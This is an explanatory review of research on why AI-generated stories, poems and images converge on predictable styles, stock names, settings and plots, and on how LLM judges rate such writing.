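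Nobody has repeated Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparisons with labels on the excerpts, so it is unclear which preferences would remain. The label effect is about as large as general readers' 57% preference for prompted AI and smaller than their 70% preference for fine-tuned AI. If the effects simply offset each other, labels would roughly cancel the first preference and leave much of the second. But labels could matter more when readers see a human and an AI excerpt side by side, and attitudes may have changed since the label experiments ended in June 2024. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a similar bias toward human authorship in both people and AI models, so an AI judge's ratings may also depend on who is named as the author.

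After the expert writers learned that they had chosen AI writing, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them. Some questioned the standards they had used, while others emphasised differences between how people and AI write. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise.

Some writers also came to believe that the purpose of writing lies more in its process and intention than in the quality of the prose. This resembles the concern with authenticity in the label experiments. These writers saw AI as a threat to their livelihoods, so their reactions may not be typical of readers. They wanted publishers and online platforms to disclose AI use, and writing programmes to put more emphasis on exceptional and distinctive styles.

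## Whether raters and models favour predictable writing

When general readers preferred AI passages to professional ones, they often said the AI's writing was easier to follow. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a broader preference of this kind. Under their typicality hypothesis, raters comparing two equally good texts tend to favour the one to which a pretrained language model assigns a higher probability. Training on those choices would make a generator's writing more predictable, even if the reward model reproduced them perfectly. The hypothesis draws on psychological research in which people came to like things they had encountered before and judged easily processed text to be truer and better.

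### Testing raters for the preference

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then measured each answer's average log probability per token under two large pretrained models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer that scored one standard deviation higher than the other on this measure was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

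The strength of the preference, α, is how much an answer's Bradley–Terry score rises for each extra unit of average log probability. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, however, and clumsy or confused sentences are usually improbable too. The regression on the matched pairs also did not control for length. Correctness has no obvious equivalent in a poem, so a test on chatbot answers is indirect evidence about taste in fiction.

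A second test measured how often a pretrained model gave the higher probability to the preferred text in four preference datasets. The rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across five models. This test did not match the texts for quality, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets. Raters' choices seem to correlate with typicality, but these tests can't show how much raters value typicality for its own sake.

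### From a slight preference to a narrow writer

Suppose a text's reward is its true quality q plus α times the log of its starting probability p:

reward = q + α × ln(p)

Preference optimisation multiplies the starting probability by exp(reward / β), as in the formula introduced earlier. Since exp((α / β) × ln(p)) is the same as p^(α/β), the result is:

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(q / β)

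If two stories are equally good, the quality term cancels out and only the power changes their odds. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5. If a pretrained model produces the first story 60% of the time and the second 40%, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. Training raises them to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the first story appears about 88% of the time. Among five equally good stories that start at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the most common would rise to 64% and the rarest would fall to about 0.3%.

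In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between raters, the minority's favourite almost disappeared because most raters liked something else. Here, a slight preference for familiar wording breaks ties in favour of the common story, even if nobody prefers its content. This preference matters most where many answers are equally good, as in fiction and jokes.

The measured α can't be used directly in this formula because the derivation uses the probability of the whole text, while the HelpSteer figures refer to the average per token. For a story of 300 tokens, an α measured per token gives a power of 1 + α / (300 × β). With α = 0.57, that is about 1.02 at β = 0.1 and 1.19 at β = 0.01, so the 60/40 split would become at most 62/38. The mechanism is sound, but a preference of the measured size would narrow the range of long stories much less than the worked example suggests, though it could matter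 more for very short answers.

### The same models as writers and as judges

If training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model favour predictable writing when it judges other texts. A developer who used such a model as a judge would then be giving lower scores to any writing model that learned to be more original. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which both have public versions from each stage of training.

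Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how surprising each story was to the pretrained model of the other family by averaging the negative log of the probability that model gave each token in the story. They placed the writing prompt before each story because a story scored alone looks improbable just because it is short. The single word "Silence" had scored 6.2 without a prompt, compared with about 2 for an ordinary story.

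Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, rather than asking for a written answer. A regression then estimated how much the judge's choice depended on the difference in surprise, with length held constant. A negative slope means that the judge tended to prefer the more predictable story.

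| Version | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Slope when asked which is "better" | Chose a story over its scrambled copy, "better" | Same, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
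| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Stories from Zephyr's SFT version were clearly more predictable than those from its base model. At each token of the SFT stories, the reading model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options, compared with about eight for the base model's stories.

Almost all of this drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before either family had learned from preference data, and DPO slightly reversed it. This fits poorly with the typicality hypothesis, which attributes the drop to preferences. However, relative to the family's own base model, the DPO stories were much more predictable to its fully trained model than the SFT stories were. Preference training may therefore have strengthened a house style without making the prose more predictable to models outside the family.

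Training barely changed how much the judges favoured predictable stories. For an average pair, OLMo-2's base judge leaned toward the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points, and the final version by about 2.8. No trained judge's lean grew by as much as one point. With only ten prompts the estimates are rough, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large an increase their data could have missed. The highest 95% upper bounds on the increase for an average pair were 2.7 points for OLMo-2 and 2.1 for Zephyr. For pairs at the 90th percentile of difference in predictability, the bounds were 4.9 and 4.3 points.

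These bounds rule out a large shift but not a small one. An increase of 2.7 points would roughly double the OLMo-2 base judge's existing lean.

The direction of the preference is even less certain. Every pair compared stories from two different training stages, and stories from later stages were usually more predictable, so a judge that favoured them might have been responding to better writing. When the researchers controlled for stage, the slopes of OLMo-2's DPO and final judges changed from negative to slightly positive. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the predicted shift.

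### When "more creative" stops working

Before interpreting a judge's choices, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it could tell a story from the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the real story in at least 80% of 60 pairs. When asked which text was better, every version passed. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed, but all five trained versions failed.

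Most of the trained judges chose whichever text was labelled "A". Zephyr's SFT version instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Asking the question in the chat format the SFT models had learned did not help, but replacing "creative" with "better" did. The "better" question contained a grammatical mistake ("The more better response is Response"), but a corrected version gave similar results on the two SFT judges.

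On real stories, a less extreme test than scrambled ones, the trained judges' answers still varied with the text. When asked which of two real stories was more creative, no trained judge favoured the more predictable one more than its base model did, and Zephyr's DPO version favoured the less predictable one. On the same question, however, judges in both families increasingly favoured longer stories with training, and the final versions' answers depended more on display order than the base models' did. For these small models, such biases are a more immediate problem than a preference for predictability. The experiment did not include much larger models, which may apply the word "creative" correctly.

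### Separating predictability from quality

A cleaner experiment would compare stories of equal quality that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final version in three ways:

- They asked for a response with a probability under 10%. The stories came out no less predictable than usual, and tended toward apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms.
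- They raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. This worked in 19 of 20 pairs but damaged the stories. In one, a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" also appears on the map.
- They paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The difference was much smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories that they read closely had serious breaks in logic.

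The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been made, and thought the more predictable story was better in six. So few pairs, four of them chosen to be extreme, can't establish a general pattern, but they illustrate the difficulty with the HelpSteer result. Raters who favour probable text may often be choosing coherent text, so a judge that does the same isn't necessarily biased.

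### Judges that favour AI-like stories

Other research has found stronger preferences in fully trained models used as judges. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people gave 441 ratings on 11 qualities, each from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories. Neither the people nor Llama was told who had written them.

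| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People's ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two qualities, elaboration and authenticity, both in favour of the AI. The judge favoured the AI on all 11. Its bias is clear for novelty, where its gap was 0.70 and the people's was 0.15, but much less clear for overall creativity, where the two gaps were almost identical. The judge's creativity gap was statistically significant because its ratings hardly varied. It gave every AI story the maximum score of 5 for creativity, so those scores are no help in choosing among the AI stories.

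Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the five writers was a Llama model, so it is better described as a preference for AI-like writing in general. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, and many probably read the human stories in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro. The translation could have reduced differences that were present in the English originals given to the judge.

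Predictability seems to be part of what the judge liked. It gave less predictable stories lower marks on every quality, even originality and novelty. People's ratings showed the same tendency more weakly, with correlations no stronger than −0.23. Among the AI stories alone, predictability was barely related to the judge's ratings, because almost all of those stories got top marks.

Earlier work supports this. Nik Khah and Bahreini describe a 2024 study by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, who found that judges gave higher scores than people did to text that the judges could easily predict, whoever had written it. A judge's apparent preference for its own writing, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported the same year, could therefore be a preference for familiar wording. In 2025, Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges also favour models related to them by ancestry or training data.

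These results are compatible with judges that barely change in post-training, because a judge can already have a preference before it starts. On the "better" question, only OLMo-2's base judge had a lean toward predictable stories that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Pretraining is a plausible source of this lean because it rewards a model for expecting common wording. But it doesn't always produce the lean, since Zephyr's base model showed none.

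The studies also used different texts. Tutone and colleagues compared writing by forum users with writing by some of the best commercial models, which differs in polish, grammar and structure as well as predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges saw only stories by small models, many of which were cut off at 220 tokens. A judge could easily favour polished AI prose over forum writing yet have little preference between two rough AI stories. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges with people, whereas the main part of the stage-by-stage experiment had no human ratings.

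Fully trained models that judge writing most likely favour AI-like text, and preference training most likely adds little to their liking for predictability itself. Researchers could test this by having a larger model, at every stage of its training, judge human and AI stories written for the same prompts and matched on readers' ratings.

### How professional writers compare

Professional fiction is a useful reference point because expert readers preferred it to prompted AI writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Sui gave a model each story up to a certain point and had it write the next sentence. He then measured how surprising the model's sentence and the author's sentence were to that same model, and repeated this with 28 models.

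Human authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models'. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a model assigns high probability to text it has just produced. To reduce this effect, Sui also measured how much the preceding story raised each sentence's probability. By this measure too, the models followed the context more closely than the human authors did. The difference was about 25% larger for creative writing than for essays or news.

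Post-training usually widened the gap in surprise between the author's sentence and the model's. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the author's sentence was 2.2 times as surprising as the model's before post-training and 3.0 times as surprising afterwards. This is in line with the drift that Nik Khah and Bahreini found. The ratio rose by 38% at that size but only 8% in the 32-billion-parameter version, so findings from small models may exaggerate the effect in large ones.

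More surprising sentences also tended to score slightly higher for quality. The average correlation was 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for the models' writing, so surprise accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in scores. Sui calls this correlation strong, but its consistent direction is more impressive than its size. The quality scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, not from readers.

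This is the opposite of the HelpSteer result, where raters favoured more typical answers. Experts and general readers also disagreed about AI prose in the blind comparisons, so different raters may want different amounts of surprise. The contrast with HelpSteer is only suggestive because the texts were so different, but it is some evidence against a fixed human preference for typical writing.

### Fine-tuning does not have to reduce variety

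Both OLMo-2 and Zephyr became more predictable during supervised fine-tuning, and in an earlier comparison of OLMo models, one model line lost most of its variety at that stage. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that imitation does not inherently make a model's output less varied. With enough examples, a model's variety should approach that of whatever it imitates.

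They measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

Suppose people split 50/30/20 among three answers. Two people chosen at random then give the same answer 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If a model splits 80/15/5, two of its answers match 66.5% of the time, so its ratio is 66.5/38, or 1.75. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's do.

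The researchers fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training, the ratios for all four were close to 1 on every survey. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two solutions were instead of requiring an exact match. The starting ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training moved both the high and the low ones toward 1.

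Whether this holds for stories is an open question. Survey questions have few possible answers, and many people answer each one. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's and the target's matching rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the model and the target. This limit is uninformative for long texts. If the divergence averages just 0.01 per token, it adds up to 3 over a 300-token story, which gives a limit of about 1.7, but two matching rates can never differ by more than 1.

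Supervised fine-tuning on answers that all sound like one polished assistant should produce a model that sounds like that assistant, so the loss of variety in OLMo-2 and Zephyr may reflect the examples they imitated more than the method. Preference optimisation is different because its formula favours high-scoring outputs however much data the developer collects, though its effect on variety still depends on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite research by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

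### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining a model by using verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method of asking for several responses and the probability of each. In their example, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the same joke about a coffee that got mugged, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different ones.

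Researchers tested about ten models on poems, stories and jokes. The scores below measure how much the answers differed in meaning, out of a maximum of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Adding probabilities accounted for about 40% of the total gain for stories but only 11% for jokes. People who compared pairs of outputs also rated verbalized sampling as the most varied method. For stories, they rated a plain list as barely more varied than single requests (2.76 against 2.74 on a four-point scale), while adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06.

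*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less favourable results for asking for probabilities. When asked for up to 50 answers to simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities with a plain list prompt and 84.3% with a prompt that also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the two prompts did about equally well. These were not creative tasks, so the extra gain for stories may still be real.

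*Verbalized Sampling* reports that quality held up in the poem test, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the poems, and a model judge may overrate AI-like writing. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, which may help explain why Zephyr's writing was no less predictable than usual when it was asked for an improbable story. The method's success doesn't confirm that raters' taste for typical text caused the sameness, since asking for several different jokes should increase variety whatever the cause.

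Developers can also change the training. Song describes methods that keep rare but good answers when selecting preference data, give unusual answers more weight, or explicitly reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Rewarding surprise alone would risk encouraging incoherent writing, since Zephyr's less predictable stories were often incoherent.

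## Where the stock characters and settings of generated stories come from

When a prompt asks for a story without giving details, language models tend to return to the same few names, jobs and places. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched for the source of the most common elements and found that they are rare in novels and web fiction, and fairly uncommon even in the stories used in one model's post-training. This makes it less likely that the models are just copying the conventions of the fiction in their training text.

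### Twenty thousand stories

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of OLMo 3. They sent each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Another language model picked out the characters' first names, their jobs and the settings. A statistical test then separated the 11 most common words from the rest:

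- three names: Elias, Mara and Elara
- seven jobs: keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor
- one place: lighthouse

At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models, which is fair for the lighthouse but not for the three names. Each model used a different name most often, except Claude, which hardly used any of them. The table gives each word's frequency per million words.

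| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

A word could make the list even if only two of the four models used it. The 88.3% therefore combines a setting that all four models use with names that each come mostly from one model.

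### Comparing the stories with novels and training data

Lighthouses and characters called Elias are rare in human-written stories on Reddit, which is evidence against the simplest explanation for their use in generated stories, that fiction is full of them. Hamilton and Mimno checked 2,700 contemporary English-language novels and 272,600 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Of the Reddit stories, 0.09% mentioned a lighthouse and 0.02% had an Elias. At most 1.4% contained any of the 11 words, based on the sum of their counts.

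They then examined OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public training data. They trained a program to pick out fiction from the web text used in pretraining and then from the post-training data, where it found 78,958 stories. The table again gives rates per million words.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | OLMo's post-training stories | OLMo's own stories | All four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
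| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. The program that identified fiction made mistakes, and any nonfiction in the web sample would lower the measured rate. But even if nine-tenths of that sample were nonfiction, the true rate for "Elias" in web fiction would be at most 40 per million.

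The last column includes three models with private training data, so the fairest test compares OLMo's stories with OLMo's data. In that comparison, the gap is smaller for "Elias", at about 17 times, but still 61 times for "Elara" and 194 times for "lighthouse". Frequency in the data is also a poor guide to which settings and jobs become defaults. "Mayor" was nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, yet OLMo used "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor".

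The three names fit the data better. Elara is the most common of them in the post-training stories, followed by Elias and then Mara. The order is the same in OLMo's own stories and reversed in novels and web fiction. OLMo also exaggerated the differences, turning a ratio of about 2 to 1 between Elara and Elias into more than 7 to 1. Preference optimisation can similarly turn a modest lead into near-total dominance. But three names would match in order by chance one time in six, so the matching order is only a hint that post-training data influenced the choice.

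### What the training data leaves open

The 11 words were more common in the later stages of OLMo's post-training. At least one of them appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 8.0% of those used for preference optimisation and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. But most of the stories with these words came from SFT, which had 2,092, compared with 918 in the other two stages combined.

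The percentages from the preference data are also hard to interpret, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers. DPO, the method used at that stage, learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, this training would have given OLMo little reason to favour lighthouses. Counting the mentions in both chosen and rejected stories would show whether the training gave it such a reason.

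Most of the post-training stories are nothing like OLMo's defaults. About three-quarters came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. Many are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contain adult material or crude humour. OLMo rarely writes such stories unless asked.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that later training may teach models to prefer the most inoffensive stories they have seen, those without copyrighted characters or sexual content, but they leave this for future research. This could explain why a model avoids fan fiction, but it doesn't explain the lighthouse setting, since a story about a school or a farm would be equally harmless. Raters' preference for typical writing also doesn't obviously explain a name as rare in web fiction as Elara.

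Another possibility is that the models learned what usually follows a bare request, such as "Write a story". Suppose 1,000 of the 78,958 training stories answered requests like that, and half of those 1,000 were set in a lighthouse. Those 500 stories would be about 0.6% of the training stories, but a model that imitated the data faithfully would set half of its answers to bare requests in a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno found that stories with the 11 words were concentrated among the generic fiction, which fits this explanation. They did not sort the training stories by how much the request specified, so the explanation is untested.

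The names of several datasets suggest that two earlier language models, R1 and QwQ, wrote the answers in them. OLMo may therefore have learned some of its stock characters from other models. If companies train on similar machine-written text, that could also explain why their models share a setting. Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models have used the relevant preference data, but checking this would require the other three companies to make their data public.

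Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe Hamilton and Mimno's work as tracing the pattern to 3,053 source stories, which overstates the evidence. Hamilton and Mimno showed that 3,053 post-training stories contain the words, but no one has trained a version of OLMo without those stories to see whether its stories still feature lighthouses. Sending the same five requests to OLMo's public versions from each stage of training would require no retraining and would at least show when the pattern begins.

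### Favourite names and what happens when users ban them

Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied names in 44,782 stories that 20 model versions wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. Each request included five simple pictures, or a list of what they showed, and the story had to use all five in order. The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name, much as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey answers.

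With ordinary requests, the chance that two of a model's characters shared a name averaged 7.3%. The most common name typically belonged to more than a fifth of a model's characters. A name given to 22% of characters adds about 4.8 percentage points to the chance of a match (0.22²), so a single name can account for most of the repetition.

These names were seldom the ones parents choose. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in official records. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but 16.6% of characters had it, compared with only 0.7% of babies. The US records end in 2008, so they would miss more recent fashions. Novelists also choose unusual names on purpose, so birth records are a weaker test of literary convention than the novels Hamilton and Mimno used.

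The favourites also varied by language. On average, only about 9 of the 50 most common names in one language were among the 50 most common in another. A model can therefore adapt its names to a language and still rely on very few names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was an exception, as its most common name was Elias in all four languages.

Next, the researchers gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The chance of a match fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but the models began repeating other names. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and a version of Gemma already trained to avoid overused phrases used Fitzwilliam 51 times. The share of characters with names found in US records fell from 52% to 20% in the English stories. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition.

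Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare banning names to squeezing a balloon, because models start to favour other names instead. The comparison is a little strong, since banning removed more than three-quarters of the repetition. Still, the new favourites show the limits of searching the training data for the source of a name. Finding where Elara came from might explain why models favour that name, but something else must explain why a model settles on so few names.

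The researchers had more success when they separated naming from writing. The model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then suggested five sets of names with probabilities, much as in verbalized sampling. This cut repetition by 89%. But each request was independent, so a favourite name could persist. In one Qwen model, Elara remained the most common name through all 209 stories. A program that recorded earlier names and rejected overused ones reduced the average chance of a match to 0.4%.

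More varied names did not clearly improve the stories. In a blind test with 44 pairs of stories, three readers, including one member of the research team, showed no significant preference between this method's names and the usual ones. Repetition is also hard to notice from one or two stories.

### Stock words in poems

A bare request might exaggerate the problem because it gives a model no details to work with. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) used more specific requests, which combined 15 poetic forms, such as haiku and sonnets, with 248 subjects. Nineteen models wrote prompts for these combinations, and 16 models answered them with about 1.1 million poems.

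Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, whatever the subject. Other words and phrases were characteristic of particular models or families. "Quiet" appeared in 66% of poems by one version of GPT-OSS. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by each Gemma model, but in no more than 2% of any other model's. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The stories showed a similar mix of shared and individual habits, with all four models often including lighthouses but using different names.

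"Light" is common in human poetry too, but Matthews and Hamilton give no figure for how common. They do compare how often models and published poets repeat the same rhymes. For each model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all the rhymes counted, compared with 12% in 1,442 poems from the Poetry Foundation.

Part of that gap comes from the sizes of the collections. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains many more rare rhymes, so the top 1% is a longer list that covers more of the total. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that the human collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model, matched for form, would make the comparison fairer.

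Matthews and Hamilton have stronger evidence that the models can produce far more rhymes than they usually do. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting rhymes within two lines of each other. Larger models used more rhymes in total, but rhyming words did not make up a significantly larger share of their vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they rarely use their full range. This happens because a model assigns some probability to thousands of rhymes, but its training and sampling settings make a few far more likely than the others, not because it lacks effort.

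### Plots and endings

Overused names and words are easy to count, but a story can avoid them all and still follow a familiar plot. *StoryScope* provides the most detailed comparison of plots. Its human stories came from published collections, and a language model turned each one into a prompt for five AI models. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the same questions about every story. The table shows some of the largest differences.

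| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Main character's choices decide the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| Ends in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Shows emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Morally ambivalent main character | 59% | 38% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

Several of these differences look like exaggerated versions of human habits. Most of the human stories had no subplots and a narrator who explained the theme, and both traits were even more common in the AI stories. The most common way to convey emotion in the human stories was to describe bodily sensations, at 38%, compared with 29% for naming the feeling. In the AI stories, those figures were 81% and 8%. The models seem to have learned a popular convention and used it almost everywhere.

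The models' main characters, however, differ from those usual in published fiction. Most of the human stories had a morally ambivalent protagonist, but most of the AI stories did not. Post-training could be responsible, since developers train assistants to be helpful and inoffensive, but *StoryScope* did not compare models before and after that training.

Some of the gaps may be smaller than they look. A prompt made from a summary probably leaves out subplots, which would make the AI models less likely to write any. The AI stories were also shorter, with a median of 3,355 words compared with 4,973 in the stories held back for testing. The two kinds were no harder to tell apart when matched for length, but the percentages in the table come from stories that were not matched. The researchers also highlighted features that separated the two groups well, and the groups differed less on many others.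 Gemini's answers agreed closely with those of two people (average kappa 0.84), though the check covered only 12 stories.

All five models could write unusual stories. Among the rarest 1% of stories, 42 were by people and 41 by AI, although the test had five times as many AI stories. Of the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

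*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) supports the finding about tidy endings. It compared characters in human stories with characters in stories by eight language models. Most human stories left something about the characters unresolved, while the models more often gave their characters a definite conclusion. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story and to stand for an idea.

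*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured tension by how hard it is to forecast where a story is going. Stories from *The New Yorker* scored 0.765 and those by ten leading models averaged 0.63, with two collections of amateur stories in between. The models' stories became predictable well before the end. If the models were simply reproducing the average of professional and amateur fiction, they should have scored between the two groups instead of below both. On EQ-Bench, a popular test of creative writing, the same models scored 81 to 84 while the human collections scored 44 to 78, so a developer who relied on that test would have little reason to change the endings.

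The models also handle settings differently from human authors. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) examined English and German stories by four models and found that they wrote more about places as characters perceive them and less about places where characters act. The difference had the same direction across models and languages, though its size varied. This is consistent with *StoryScope*, in which 82% of AI stories and 57% of human ones made prominent use of smell.

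Generated stories can also repeat plots. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* describes a 2025 study in *PNAS* that found the same plot elements recurring across a model's stories, while models rarely recreated human authors' plots. A familiar type of ending can come from fiction in general, but the same twist in story after story more likely comes from the model itself.

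### Stock scenes in pictures

Image generators use some conventions that plainly come from people. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how generators depict abstract ideas, GPT-Image-2 made three pictures of marriage and three of freedom. Rings and hearts recurred in the pictures of marriage, and open arms or released birds in those of freedom. These are old symbols that most viewers will recognise. Other models depicted the same ideas differently, so these symbols were one option among several. Three pictures per idea are too few to show how often GPT-Image-2 uses them.

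Other recurring images have no such obvious source. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that very different prompts produced nearly the same picture when the generator didn't recognise them. The recurring images included a figure the researchers named "Lady-Birdhead", as well as people, birds, clouds, trees and flowers, sometimes merged into strange creatures. Asking for another style changed a picture's look but not its subject. These subjects are familiar from art, but this particular combination seems to come from the generator itself.

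In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what happens when models work from each other's output. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a sentence, and the vision-language model LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt, and the cycle repeated 100 times. The researchers started from 100 deliberately varied sentences and ran each at seven levels of randomness, for 700 runs in total.

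The pictures usually drifted far from their original subject. One run started with a prime minister studying documents before a possible war, moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Increasing the randomness made each step more variable but led to much the same scenes.

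The number 12 needs some caution because the grouping method always divides pictures into groups, and the researchers used a rule of thumb to choose how many. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as sport and action, or landscapes and animals. The experiment shows clearly that certain scenes recur, but the paper's summary uses the phrase "nearly identical", which is too strong for such a range of pictures.

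The 50-word limit may also have contributed, since a short description drops unusual details first. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, while the choice of image generator accounted for 0.2%. All 16 combinations of four generators and four describers still ended in generic scenes.

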